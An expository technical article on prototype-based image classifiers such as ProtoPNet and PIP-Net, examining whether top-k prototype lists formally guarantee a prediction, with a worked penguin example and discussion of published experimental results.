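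ProtoPNet can easily contain such substitutes because it has ten prototypes per class, and sometimes two are identical. This may be why it does well in the retention experiment of Davoodi and colleagues but scores only 9.36 when Alehdaghi and colleagues remove its largest contributor. The damage grows quickly once the substitutes are removed too. Removing three prototypes, apparently also chosen by contribution, gives 31.7, and removing five gives 75.50. The two studies used different encoders and measures, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

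In the example with shared prototypes, the hooked beak was necessary for the decision but not sufficient. It would look like a complete explanation if we ran only a deletion test, and an inadequate one if we ran only a retention test.

Permanently removing a prototype from the model is a different operation. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) reports that removing 10 of the 21 prototypes from a skin cancer classifier substantially reduced its accuracy. The researchers then generated 25 more prototypes and removed the same 10, along with 9 of the new ones. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and matched the original accuracy. A model can therefore learn to do without certain prototypes if it has alternatives, but those prototypes may still have played a part in the original model's decisions.

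### What should replace a removed prototype

The results of both tests depend on the value that replaces a removed activation. Neither Davoodi and colleagues nor Alehdaghi and colleagues state which value they used. Setting the activation to zero drops the prototype from the sum, but a zero activation is not the same as no information.

ProtoPNet never produces an activation of exactly zero for a real image. Even a distant prototype might have an activation of 0.10, and these small activations add up because each class has ten prototypes. Suppose a top-10 list contains all the prototypes of the predicted class, with weights of 1 for their own class and 0 for the others. Replacing the omitted activations with 0.10 instead of zero adds one point to every other class's score. Replacing them with 0.69, which corresponds to a squared distance of 1, adds 6.9 points and could reverse a close decision.

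Setting omitted prototypes to zero also favours the predicted class when most of the listed prototypes belong to it, because it removes the rivals' points. Keeping only the royal beak removes 35 of the royal penguin's points but all 47 of the emperor penguin's, so the winning margin rises from 68 to 80. A stricter test would remove the winner's unlisted points and leave the rival's score intact. The woodpecker example barely passes this test, because the three displayed prototypes of the red-bellied woodpecker supply 16.929 points and the red-cockaded woodpecker's full score is 16.886. Setting every omitted prototype to zero would make the same list look far more secure.

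An activation of zero means something different in other networks. Soria and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. Zero is the middle of that range, so replacing a negative activation with zero would raise it. In ProtoPool, zero means that the prototype matches every region equally well. If Davoodi and colleagues replaced removed activations with zero throughout, they did not apply quite the same test to all five networks.

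Another approach is to cover part of the image and recompute the activations. Alehdaghi and colleagues placed rectangles over the region that matched the most activated concept, hiding 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the image. PCMNet's accuracy fell more gradually than ProtoPNet's or PIP-Net's. But the rectangle also hides whatever other prototypes matched in that region, so the test does not isolate one prototype. Turbé and colleagues add that a network may perform worse on images with missing pixels only because they differ from the training images.

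### Average activations

Replacing an activation with the prototype's average over a set of images avoids values that the network never produces for that prototype. The test then measures how the decision depends on the activation's difference from that average, rather than on the prototype's whole contribution.

The two penguin images can serve as a very small reference set. Their average activations are 3.5 for the emperor beak, 5 for the emperor yellow neck patch, 1 for the black back and white belly, 8 for the royal beak and 2 for the royal yellow crests. If we keep the royal beak's activation from the first image and set the others to these averages, the royal penguin wins by 115 points to 92. The top-1 list passes the retention test again, but with a margin of 23 instead of 80.

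Using averages instead of zero reverses the result of the deletion test. The royal beak's average is 8, the same as its activation in the first image, so replacing it changes nothing and the network still predicts royal penguin. The first image differs from the average in its weak match with the two emperor prototypes. Both results are correct. Using zero shows that royal penguin would not have won without the beak's 80 points, while using averages shows that the beak does not explain why the network classified these two images differently.

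Averages also have drawbacks. They depend on the reference images, so a set dominated by royal penguins would give different values from a balanced one. They can also be inconsistent with the top-2 list. The list for the first image has activations of 8 and 3, so every other prototype's activation must be at most 3, but the emperor beak's average is 3.5. And a set of averages may not match any possible image, since prototypes that never activate together can all have moderate averages.

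Researchers could instead take all the omitted activations from another real image, repeat this for many images and report how often the class stays the same. This would preserve how the omitted prototypes vary together, although they might still combine unrealistically with the listed activations. If only the royal beak is kept from the first penguin image and the other four activations come from the second, the result matches the second image's activations exactly, and the prediction changes to emperor penguin.

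## When a list of top prototypes guarantees the class

The royal beak passes the retention test with only some replacement values. To show that a list guarantees the class, one has to consider every combination of activations that the list allows, including those least favourable to the predicted class. This requirement comes from formal explainable AI, which explains classifiers by logical proof instead of by tests on selected inputs.

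### Facts that force a prediction

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. In logic, an abduction problem consists of a background theory, an observation and a set of possible hypotheses. A solution is a subset of these hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied this scheme to classifiers. The theory is the classifier, written as a set of constraints. The observation is the predicted class, and the hypotheses are the values of the input's features. An abductive explanation for an input v with class c is then a set E of features such that

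for every input x: if x has the same value as v for each feature in E, then x gets class c

The full set of features always meets this condition, because only v itself has all of v's values, but interesting explanations are much smaller. An explanation is subset-minimal if removing any fact breaks the guarantee, and cardinality-minimal if no sufficient set has fewer facts.

An input can have several minimal explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a model that takes two integers and outputs class 2 if both are zero or less, and class 1 otherwise. The pair (3, 2) gets class 1, and either value alone is enough to guarantee that class. To find a subset-minimal explanation, their algorithm starts with all the input's feature values and tries to drop each one in turn, using a solver to check whether the remaining values still guarantee the class. This takes one solver call per feature, whereas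 finding a smallest explanation can take exponentially many.

The number of facts an explanation needs also depends on how far the other features may vary. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses a definition in which each feature outside the explanation can take any value between a lower and an upper bound. Narrower bounds leave fewer inputs to rule out, so fewer facts may be enough.

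Explanations that look reasonable often fail this standard. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, examined Anchor, a method that explains a prediction by exploring nearby inputs. In their example, an animal classifier labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchor explains the label by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. The dataset also contains a toad with none of these, which the classifier labels an amphibian. Their own method produced a longer explanation that guarantees the reptile label: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

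Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation optimistic if some input fits it but the model gives that input a different class, and pessimistic if it includes facts it doesn't need. They tested the explanation method Anchor on five datasets with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Anchor's explanations were optimistic for more than 99 per cent of inputs on two of the datasets and more than 80 per cent on two others.

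### From pixels to prototypes

An abductive explanation of an image classifier in terms of its input features is a set of pixels such that any image containing them gets the same class. Soria and colleagues doubt that such a set means much to a person. Finding one also requires many calls to a solver, and the underlying problem is generally NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The researchers therefore keep the definition but replace the pixels with facts about prototypes and latent patches.

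Let f(x) be the grid of latent patches that the encoder produces for image x. An abductive latent explanation (ALE) of image v with class c is a set E of latent features, usually pairs of a prototype and a latent patch. The set implies a condition on the latent patches, which must be true of f(v) and must satisfy the following:

for every image x: if f(x) meets the condition, then the network assigns x to class c

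The set of all pairs is always an ALE. An ALE is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is an ALE, which means that for each proper subset, some image meets its weaker condition but gets a different class.

Soria and colleagues (2026) divide the content of an ALE into explicit facts, which a person can read, and implicit facts, which follow from the explicit ones. For example, a patch's similarity to one prototype can limit its similarity to another, because the distances among the three must be compatible. In a top-k explanation, the implicit facts come from the ranking.

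### What a top-k list implies

A top-k list shows only k prototypes, but it limits the activations of all the others. Let m be the lowest activation on the list. An image fits the list if it meets two conditions:

- Each listed prototype has exactly the activation given for it.
- Every other prototype has an activation between 0 and m.

The upper limit holds because any prototype with an activation above m would be on the list. The lower limit comes from ProtoPNet's similarity formula, which never gives a negative number. Soria and colleagues leave the lower limit out of their formal definition of a ProtoPNet explanation but add it when they calculate the bounds.

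The top-1 list for the first penguin image is the royal beak with an activation of 8, which implies that every other activation lies between 0 and 8. The second penguin image meets this condition:

| Prototype | First image | Second image | Allowed by the top-1 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 0 to 8 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 0 to 8 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 1 | 0 to 8 |
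| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | exactly 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 2 | 0 to 8 |
| Predicted class | royal | emperor | |

This counterexample shows that the list does not guarantee royal penguin. The list is optimistic, like Anchor's account of the pit viper. The top-2 list excludes this counterexample because it requires an activation of 3 for the emperor yellow neck patch, and the second image has 7. That doesn't prove the top-2 list is sufficient, because other images might fit it and get a different class.

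### Checking the worst case

Nobody can inspect every image that fits a list. Soria and colleagues instead calculate the activations that would hurt the predicted class most. For predicted class c and a rival r, the check has four steps:

1. Keep the listed activations as they are.
2. Set each unlisted prototype to m if its weight for r is at least as large as its weight for c.
3. Set every other unlisted prototype to 0.
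4. Compute the scores of c and r from these activations.

If c still scores higher than r, r cannot win for any image that fits the list. The list guarantees the class if c passes this check against every rival.

For the top-1 list of the first penguin image, m is 8. The emperor beak, the emperor yellow neck patch and the black back and white belly all have larger weights for emperor penguin, so their activations go up to 8. The royal yellow crests favour royal penguin, so their activation goes down to 0. The worst-case scores are

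emperor penguin: 10 × 8 + 10 × 8 + 7 × 8 = 216

royal penguin: 5 × 8 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 0 = 120

The list falls 96 points short of guaranteeing the class. Soria and colleagues do not do this calculation for their example, but the weights they give are enough to do it.

One can also compute the result directly as a margin. In the notation used earlier for weights and activations, the smallest margin that the list allows is

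guaranteed margin = sum over listed j of (w(c, j) − w(r, j)) × a(j) − m × sum over unlisted j of max(0, w(r, j) − w(c, j))

The first part is the listed prototypes' contribution to the margin, and the second is the most the unlisted prototypes could subtract from it. For the royal beak alone, this gives 80 − 8 × (10 + 10 + 2) = −96.

### Why one check per rival is enough

With 2,000 prototypes, a list of ten leaves 1,990 activations unspecified. Even if each could only be 0 or m, the number of combinations would have about 600 digits. The same difficulty arises in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which defines abductive explanations over concepts that are either present in an image or absent from it. The computation needed for its checks grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

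ProtoPNet's linear last layer avoids the problem. The rival's lead over the predicted class is

lead of r over c = sum over all j of (w(r, j) − w(c, j)) × a(j)

Each term depends on only one activation, so one can maximize the terms separately. A term with a positive weight difference is largest when its activation is as high as the list allows, and a term with a negative difference is largest when its activation is as low as possible. These choices give the largest possible lead. The argument still holds if the class scores include constant terms, because they only shift the lead by a fixed amount.

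A verified list is sufficient to guarantee class c. Any image that fits the list has activations within the limits, so a rival's lead on that image cannot exceed its worst-case lead. If the worst-case lead is negative, the rival scores below c on that image. The same reasoning applies to every other rival, so the network must predict c.

Each rival needs its own check because an activation that helps one rival may hurt another. For 200 bird species, that means 199 checks of 2,000 terms each, or 398,000 terms in total, about as many as the last layer computes to classify one image. The checks don't require a solver or another run of the encoder.

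Under Soria and colleagues' definition, a list qualifies if the predicted class scores at least as high as every rival in the worst case. An image could therefore fit the list but produce a tie, and its predicted class would depend on how the network breaks ties. Their algorithm avoids this by requiring the predicted class to score strictly higher.

### Adding prototypes until every rival loses

The number of prototypes needed to guarantee the class is not known in advance, so Soria and colleagues' algorithm adds prototypes to the list one at a time, from most to least activated. After each addition, it checks the remaining rival classes and rules out those that can no longer win. It stops when no rivals remain.

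Once the algorithm has ruled out a rival class, it never needs to check that class again, because adding a prototype to the list cannot lower the guaranteed margin. Each addition fixes an activation that could previously vary, and the limit m falls or stays the same, so every image that fits the longer list also fits the shorter one. The algorithm must eventually stop unless two classes tie for first place on the image, because a list of all the prototypes fixes every activation and its guaranteed margin is the actual margin.

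The first penguin image needs two prototypes. Adding the emperor yellow neck patch, with an activation of 3, lowers m from 8 to 3. In the worst case, the emperor beak and the black back and white belly now have activations of 3, and the royal yellow crests remain at 0:

emperor penguin: 10 × 3 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 81

royal penguin: 5 × 3 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 0 = 95

Royal penguin wins by 14 points even in the worst case, so the algorithm stops. The top-2 list is sufficient.

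The second penguin image, which the network classifies as an emperor penguin, needs four of the five prototypes:

| Prototype added | Limit m | Worst-case emperor score | Worst-case royal score | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 7 | 70 | 185 | −115 |
| Emperor beak | 6 | 130 | 170 | −40 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 130 | 110 | 20 |

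The top-3 list for this image passed the retention test by 130 points to 80 when the omitted activations were set to zero. The list doesn't guarantee the class, though, because the royal yellow crests prototype could have an activation as high as 6, which would add 90 points to royal penguin's score.

A list that passes the worst-case check also passes the retention test with zeros or any other replacement values between 0 and m, because the check covers every value in that range for each unlisted prototype. A list can pass the retention test with zeros and still fail the worst-case check, as with the royal beak on the first image.

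Soria and colleagues call their algorithm's result cardinality-minimal because the algorithm adds prototypes in a fixed order and stops as soon as the list is sufficient. The result is the shortest top-k list that passes the check. A different kind of explanation, with facts chosen in another order, might need more or fewer of them.

### When ProtoPNet's lists can pass

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, which makes it hard for a short list to guarantee the predicted class. Suppose each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, and every prototype on the list belongs to the predicted class. Each rival class then has ten unlisted prototypes that could all reach m, so the listed activations must add up to more than 10 × m to guarantee the prediction.

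A top-1 list can never meet this condition, because its only activation would have to exceed ten times itself. A top-2 list meets it only if the higher activation is more than nine times the lower one. The two most activated prototypes of the red-bellied woodpecker in Chen and colleagues' example have similarities of 6.499 and 4.392, a ratio of about 1.5, so the list would fall far short with these simplified weights.

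By contrast, a top-10 list that contains all ten prototypes of the predicted class passes unless all ten activations are equal. None of them is below m, so their sum is at least 10 × m. The same results hold if prototypes have weights of −0.5 for other classes, because the predicted class's and the rival's prototypes then count 1.5 times as much towards the margin. Real images often activate prototypes of several classes strongly, and Soria and colleagues' verified lists for bird photographs contained more than 200 prototypes on average.

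### A sufficient list is not a list of reasons

Adding the emperor yellow neck patch prototype to the list for the first penguin image raises the guaranteed margin from −96 to 14, which completes the guarantee even though this prototype is evidence for the wrong class.

That gain of 110 points has two sources. The list now gives the neck patch's activation as 3, when it could previously have been as high as 8, which takes 50 points away from emperor penguin in the worst case. The other 60 points come from the maximum for unlisted prototypes falling from 8 to 3. Of these, 50 come from the emperor beak and 10 from the black back and white belly. The neck patch therefore helps because its activation is modest and no unlisted prototype can exceed it.

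If its activation were higher, the top-2 list would be weaker. At 4, the worst case would be 108 points for emperor penguin and 100 for royal penguin, and the algorithm would have to add the royal yellow crests as well. The last prototype added to the second image's list, the royal yellow crests, is also evidence for the losing class, but it completes the guarantee because its activation is only 2.

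A list of only the prototypes that support royal penguin would not guarantee that class. Suppose an explanation listed activations of 8 for the royal beak and 2 for the royal yellow crests, and included the fact that no prototype was more active than the beak. Emperor penguin could still win by 216 points to 150. This pair is also not the top-2 list, because the neck patch was more active than the crests.

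The top-2 list should therefore be read as showing that the royal beak matched strongly, the emperor neck patch matched much less strongly, and no other prototype matched better than the neck patch, rather than as two reasons for royal penguin. The guarantee depends on the last of these facts, although no picture in the list shows it. Similarly, in a network with 2,000 prototypes, a top-10 list implies that none of the 1,990 unlisted prototypes matched better than the tenth.

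### Choosing the facts that help most

The importance of weak matches is clearer without the limit that the ranking provides. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find a smallest sufficient explanation for a two-class linear classifier. For each feature, the method calculates how much the margin would fall if that feature moved from its actual value to its worst possible one. It then adds features to the explanation, largest loss first, until the class is certain. The method is fast because sorting the features takes most of the time.

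One can apply this method to the first penguin image by treating the activations as features. Suppose every activation can lie anywhere between 0 and 10:

| Prototype | Activation | Worst value for royal penguin | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 70 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 10 | 18 |

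The losses add up to 288 points and the actual margin is 68, so with nothing fixed the worst-case margin is −220. A sufficient explanation must prevent more than 220 points of loss. The first three rows prevent 240, so the smallest sufficient explanation is the emperor beak, the royal beak and the emperor yellow neck patch.

The emperor beak's very weak match is the most useful fact, but ranking by activation would put that prototype last, tied with the black back and white belly. The top-2 list guarantees the class without naming the emperor beak only because the ranking already limits that prototype's activation to at most 3.

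This method does not carry over directly to a network with many classes, because the order of the losses can differ between rival classes. It still shows that activation is a poor guide to which facts a guarantee needs, since the best facts are those that rule out the largest losses.

### Which images the guarantee covers

Taken literally, a top-k list's guarantee covers only images with exactly the listed activations. Few photographs besides the original would activate the royal beak prototype at exactly 8 and the neck patch prototype at exactly 3.

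The check often proves more than this. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that a numerical feature needs a limit on only one side, because moving it in the favourable direction cannot reverse the prediction. In the penguin example, strengthening the royal beak activation can only raise the royal penguin score, while weakening the neck patch activation can only lower the emperor penguin score. The same calculation therefore shows that the network will predict royal penguin for every image in which the royal beak has an activation of at least 8 and no other prototype exceeds 3.

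The weights also give a more general rule. Suppose the royal beak has activation r and no other prototype exceeds t. In the worst case, emperor penguin scores 27 × t and royal penguin scores 10 × r + 5 × t, so royal penguin is certain to win whenever r is more than 2.2 times t. This rule covers many images and is easier to understand than a list of exact activations, but it is this simple only because the network is so small.

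The guarantee also depends on the lowest activation the network can produce. Soria and colleagues (2026) note that the algorithm works for any prototype network once the lower limit matches its design. For ProtoPNet, zero is a safe limit but slightly too low, which may occasionally make a list one prototype longer than necessary. With cosine similarity, the minimum is −1. If the penguin network had that minimum, the royal yellow crests could lower royal penguin's score by 15 points, and the top-2 list would fail by 81 points to 80.

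A failed check is harder to interpret than a successful one because some of the worst-case combinations it considers may be impossible. The calculation lets each unlisted activation vary independently, but the actual activations all come from the same image. A patch that closely matches one prototype cannot also closely match a very different one. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* identifies a similar problem with ordinary abductive explanations, whose definitions suit independent features. Ignoring the constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations.

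The check can therefore reject a sufficient list. In the worst case for the royal beak, all three prototypes that favour emperor penguin match as strongly as the beak, while the royal yellow crests do not match at all. An encoder might never produce this combination, even from an artificial image. Proving that a list is insufficient requires an actual image that fits the list but gets another class. Soria and colleagues could assume such an image for their penguins, but for a trained network someone would have to find one.

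## How many top prototypes a guarantee needs in practice

The penguin network needs two of its five prototypes to guarantee the class of one image and four to guarantee the class of the other. Soria and colleagues ran the same algorithm on networks trained with real images. It adds prototypes, starting with the most activated, until no other class can win. Most of the resulting lists were far longer than those users normally see. They concluded that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading, but their measurements don't support so strong a claim.

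### ProtoPNet on seven datasets

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet for each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of animals and everyday objects. In the other four, the network must distinguish similar kinds of flower, pet, car or bird. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed to guarantee the prediction.

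| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in network | All images | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions | Average share of prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98 | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled | 9 |
| Stanford Cars | 90 | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 41 |
| Oxford Pets | 82 | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 21 |
| CUB-200 | 84 | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 12 |
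| Oxford Flowers | 72 | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 90 |

The MNIST average probably comes from a small sample, because Soria and colleagues had no incorrect predictions to report. A network with 98 per cent accuracy would misclassify about 200 of the 10,000 digits in the standard test set.

The number of prototypes in a network does not determine how many a guarantee needs. The car and bird networks have almost the same number of prototypes, but the bird lists are nearly ten times as long. On CIFAR-100, a guarantee takes nine tenths of the prototypes, so the explanation is nearly as long as the whole calculation.

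Soria and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot use such lists. They call the length a "key finding" about current prototype networks, not a limitation of their method. In an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues wrote that it would be dishonest to call hundreds of prototypes and scores interpretable. If an explanation cannot be both sufficient and short, they considered sufficiency more important.

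### Why a list can run to hundreds

Lists become this long because of the stopping rule. With the simplified weights used earlier (1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for the others), every rival class can score at least 10 × m in the worst case, where m is the lowest activation on the list. The algorithm therefore cannot stop until m falls below a tenth of the predicted class's score.

If that score is 20, the list must include every prototype with an activation of 2 or more, whatever its class. A photograph of a sparrow could easily activate hundreds of prototypes of other small brown birds at that level. If few prototypes of other classes reach the threshold, the list can end once it contains most or all of the predicted class's ten prototypes. The averages of 8.8 for MNIST and 12.3 for correctly classified cars are consistent with the latter case. Soria and colleagues do not report the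 activations, so readers cannot check how well this account of the averages fits each dataset.

### List length as a warning of error

Wrong predictions needed longer lists than correct ones on all six datasets with average lengths for both. The difference was largest for cars, where the average list for an error was 11 times as long. It was 2.7 times as long for flowers, between 1.6 and 1.8 times for birds, pets and CIFAR-10, and only 8 per cent longer for CIFAR-100. The workshop paper reports a similar pattern for a less accurate bird network with a VGG-19 encoder, which classified 68 per cent of images correctly. Its lists averaged 306 prototypes for correct predictions, 673 for errors and 427 overall.

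Soria and colleagues therefore suggest that an explanation's length could measure the model's uncertainty. They cite related work that uses explanation size to detect inputs unlike the training data.

A link between list length and error is plausible because the guaranteed margin can never exceed the actual one. When two classes have similar scores, a little uncertainty about the unlisted prototypes could change the winner, so the list must be longer. The first penguin image has a margin of 68 points and needs two prototypes, while the second has a margin of 22 and needs four. Mistakes are often close decisions, as when ProtoPNet mislabelled the Wilson's warbler by less than 3 points.

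But if an explanation's length mostly reflects the margin, one could use the margin itself, which the network already computes. Length may add some information because it also depends on how many other prototypes matched almost as well. Soria and colleagues do not compare the two, so it is unclear whether running the algorithm improves on looking at the class scores.

The averages also don't show how often a warning would be wrong. Suppose the car network flagged every prediction that needed at least 100 prototypes. Correct predictions need 12.3 on average, so at most 12.3 per cent of them can need 100 or more. At 90 per cent accuracy, this allows up to 11 false alarms per hundred images, while only about ten per hundred are misclassified. The actual number of false alarms may be much lower, but calculating it requires the full distribution of list lengths. On CIFAR-100, where the two averages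 are 868 and 941 out of 1,000, a useful threshold seems unlikely.

### Results for other prototype networks

In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the experiment to other designs. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, PIP-Net, TesNet and a Gaussian variant of ProtoPNet in which each prototype has its own width, so the same distance can be a good match for one prototype and a poor one for another. The table gives the average length of the top-k lists that guarantee the class, with standard deviations.

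| Network | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 ± 254 | 99 ± 72 | 314 ± 218 |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 ± 44 |
| PIP-Net | 135 ± 29 | 131 ± 13 | 18 ± 38 |
| TesNet | 295 ± 166 | about 16 ± 18 | 58 ± 156 |
| Gaussian variant | 257 ± 237 | 63 ± 34 | 95 ± 211 |

The TesNet figure for pets is converted from a relative size of 4.4 ± 4.8 per cent, assuming ten prototypes for each of the 37 breeds. ProtoPool has results only for birds because the researchers did not manage to train it on the other two datasets.

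PIP-Net has the shortest lists for birds and flowers but the longest for pets, while TesNet has the shortest for pets and the longest for flowers. Accuracy does not explain the differences between designs on birds, since all five bird networks classified 81 to 87 per cent of images correctly.

Some of the variation may come from training. Soria and colleagues have published three averages for ProtoPNet on the same bird dataset, 427, 239 and 314. The last two come from networks with almost the same accuracy, about 84 per cent. Their 2026 paper reports no repeated training runs, so a difference of 75 prototypes between two designs might have little to do with the designs.

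They prefer to compare designs by relative size, the length of a list divided by the longest possible list. ProtoPool's list has 67 prototypes, or 30.5 per cent of its small pool, while TesNet's has 58, or 2.9 per cent of its prototypes. Relative size shows how much of the network the guarantee needs, but a person still has to look at 67 pictures for ProtoPool and 58 for TesNet.

The standard deviations matter as much as the averages. For PIP-Net, TesNet and the Gaussian variant on birds, the standard deviation is well above the mean. Since every list has at least one prototype, this suggests many short lists and a few very long ones. PIP-Net's lists could therefore average 18 prototypes even if most contain fewer than ten.

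### PIP-Net's sparse last layer

PIP-Net's design allows another kind of guarantee. At each position in the image grid, the network divides a total of 1 among its prototypes. A prototype's activation is the largest share it receives at any position, so it lies between 0 and 1. The last layer multiplies these activations by class weights that are never negative and mostly zero.

Nauta explains why ordinary training does not produce enough zero weights. Suppose three classes have scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. Softmax, the usual conversion to probabilities, gives 0.5, 98.3 and 1.2 per cent. The second class already has such a high probability that reducing the other two scores would improve the training result very little, so unnecessary weights survive. During training, PIP-Net therefore replaces each score s with log(s² + 1) before applying softmax. The same scores then give 4.8, 84.6 and 10.6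 per cent, so training still pushes the two lower scores towards zero. When PIP-Net classifies new images, it uses the simple weighted sums without the log step.

With a ConvNeXt encoder, 99.3 per cent of the weights in Nauta's bird network were zero. On average, ten prototypes per prediction had an activation above 0.1 and a non-zero weight for some class, and four of these supported the predicted class.

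Soria and colleagues use these zeros to build what they call a sparse-weight explanation:

1. List every prototype with a non-zero weight for the predicted class. Their activations determine its score exactly.
2. Calculate each rival's highest possible score by giving every unlisted prototype an activation of 1.
3. If a rival could still win, take the one with the highest possible score and add the prototype whose actual activation reduces that score most.
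4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predicted class beats every rival.

Step 3 tends to choose prototypes that are important to the rival but nearly absent from the image, so a ranking by activation would place them near the bottom.

The penguin network's weights are also non-negative, so the method applies to the first image if we again assume that no activation can exceed 10. Royal penguin's score of 115 depends only on the three prototypes with non-zero weights for it: the royal beak, the royal yellow crests, and the black back and white belly. Emperor penguin gets 7 points from the black back and white belly and could get 100 from each of its own two prototypes, or 207 in total. Adding the emperor beak, whose actual activation is 1, lowers this limit to 117. That is still 2 points above royal penguin's score, so the method also has to add the emperor yellow neck patch. The explanation then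 includes all five prototypes. The top-2 list was enough because its ranking limits every unlisted activation to 3, whereas the sparse-weight explanation allows unlisted activations of up to 10.

The same comparison gave mixed results on the trained networks. The sparse-weight explanations were shorter on average than the top-k lists for pets (30 ± 16 prototypes against 131 ± 13) and flowers (103 ± 55 against 135 ± 29). For birds they were much longer, with 28.1 per cent of PIP-Net's 768 prototypes, or about 216, against 18 for the top-k lists.

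The bird result makes sense if PIP-Net's activations drop sharply after the first few prototypes. Once a top-k list reaches a nearly absent prototype, all the unlisted ones are limited to almost zero, which weakens all 199 rivals at once. By contrast, a sparse-weight explanation may have to add prototypes for one rival after another. The long top-k lists for pets are harder to explain. Many active prototypes may have no weight for any class, so they take up places in the ranking without affecting a score. In Nauta's own pet network, only 172 of the 768 prototypes had any non-zero weight.

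Soria and colleagues conclude that sparse, non-negative last layers are "inherently more compatible with formal verification". PIP-Net's results for birds and flowers support this, but on pets even its shorter explanations were almost twice as long as TesNet's.

### Does an average above ten show that most lists fail?

In 2025, Soria and colleagues claimed that nearly all original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, referring to lists of the ten most activated prototypes. They describe ten as the usual choice of k, and ProtoPNet normally assigns ten prototypes to each class. Their evidence is that the average sufficient list had more than ten prototypes on every dataset except MNIST.

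An average does not show how many images need more than ten prototypes. The two penguin images need three on average, but a top-3 list is enough for only one of them. In the car network, errors make up a tenth of the predictions but contribute more than half of the total length.

One can calculate the smallest share of images that must need more than ten prototypes. It occurs when every such image needs all the prototypes in the network and every other image needs exactly ten. If N is the number of prototypes, then

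smallest possible share = (average length − 10) / (N − 10)

For the 2025 networks, this gives 90 per cent for CIFAR-100, 35 per cent for CIFAR-10, 27 per cent for flowers, 19 per cent for pets, 12 per cent for birds and less than 1 per cent for cars. The true shares are probably higher, since this pattern is extreme, but only the CIFAR-100 average is high enough on its own to establish anything like "nearly all".

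The standard deviations from 2026 allow a better estimate. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far below its mean. If s is the standard deviation across images, it gives

share needing ten or fewer ≤ s² / (s² + (average length − 10)²)

For ProtoPNet on birds, the right-hand side is 218² / (218² + 304²), or 34 per cent, so at least 66 per cent of the images need more than ten prototypes. The minimum is 60 per cent for pets and 36 per cent for flowers. These figures come from different networks from those of 2025, but they support the view that ProtoPNet's top-10 lists usually fail on birds and pets. They do not show that nearly all of the lists fail.

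The workshop paper goes further and says that the ten most activated prototypes are "never enough" for its bird network. This claim covers every image, and it holds for that network if the researchers checked each one. However, the paper reports only averages, and Soria and colleagues later wrote "usually not enough" instead. The algorithm already finds how many prototypes each image needs, so the researchers could report the share of images that need more than ten without running another experiment.

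Shorter lists are less likely to guarantee the class. With the simplified weights of 1 and 0, a list of three can guarantee it only if the two highest activations add up to more than nine times the third. Few images are likely to meet that condition, and the figures by Chen and colleagues show three prototypes for each class.

Soria and colleagues could also reply that the exact share matters little to the person reading a list. Even if ten prototypes were enough for half of all images, the reader couldn't tell from the list whether they were enough for this one, so someone would have to run the check.

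### Activations that no photograph may produce

The long lists do not prove the workshop paper's claim that some samples match ProtoPNet's explanations even though the network assigns them a different class, because the encoder might never produce the worst-case activations. Many of these explanations are unproven, but the experiments don't show how many are false.

The best answer to this objection is that a reader cannot tell which combinations are possible. To rely on the list in a safety-critical setting, the reader needs a reason to exclude the bad combinations, and the list doesn't provide one.

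Some of these combinations may also be more plausible than they seem. ProtoPNet uses each prototype's best match anywhere in the image, so evidence for one species does not have to displace evidence for another. For example, a second bird of a rival species, blurred in the corner of a photograph, could raise the activations of many of the rival's prototypes while leaving the matches on the first bird almost unchanged. This would not reproduce the full worst case, which also sets the predicted class's unlisted prototypes to zero. But the predicted class can still change if the image comes close enough to the worst case to eliminate the margin.

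### The list and the table of points

The claim also depends on what counts as ProtoPNet's explanation. Soria and colleagues define it as the top-k list, so their result doesn't apply directly to the table of points.

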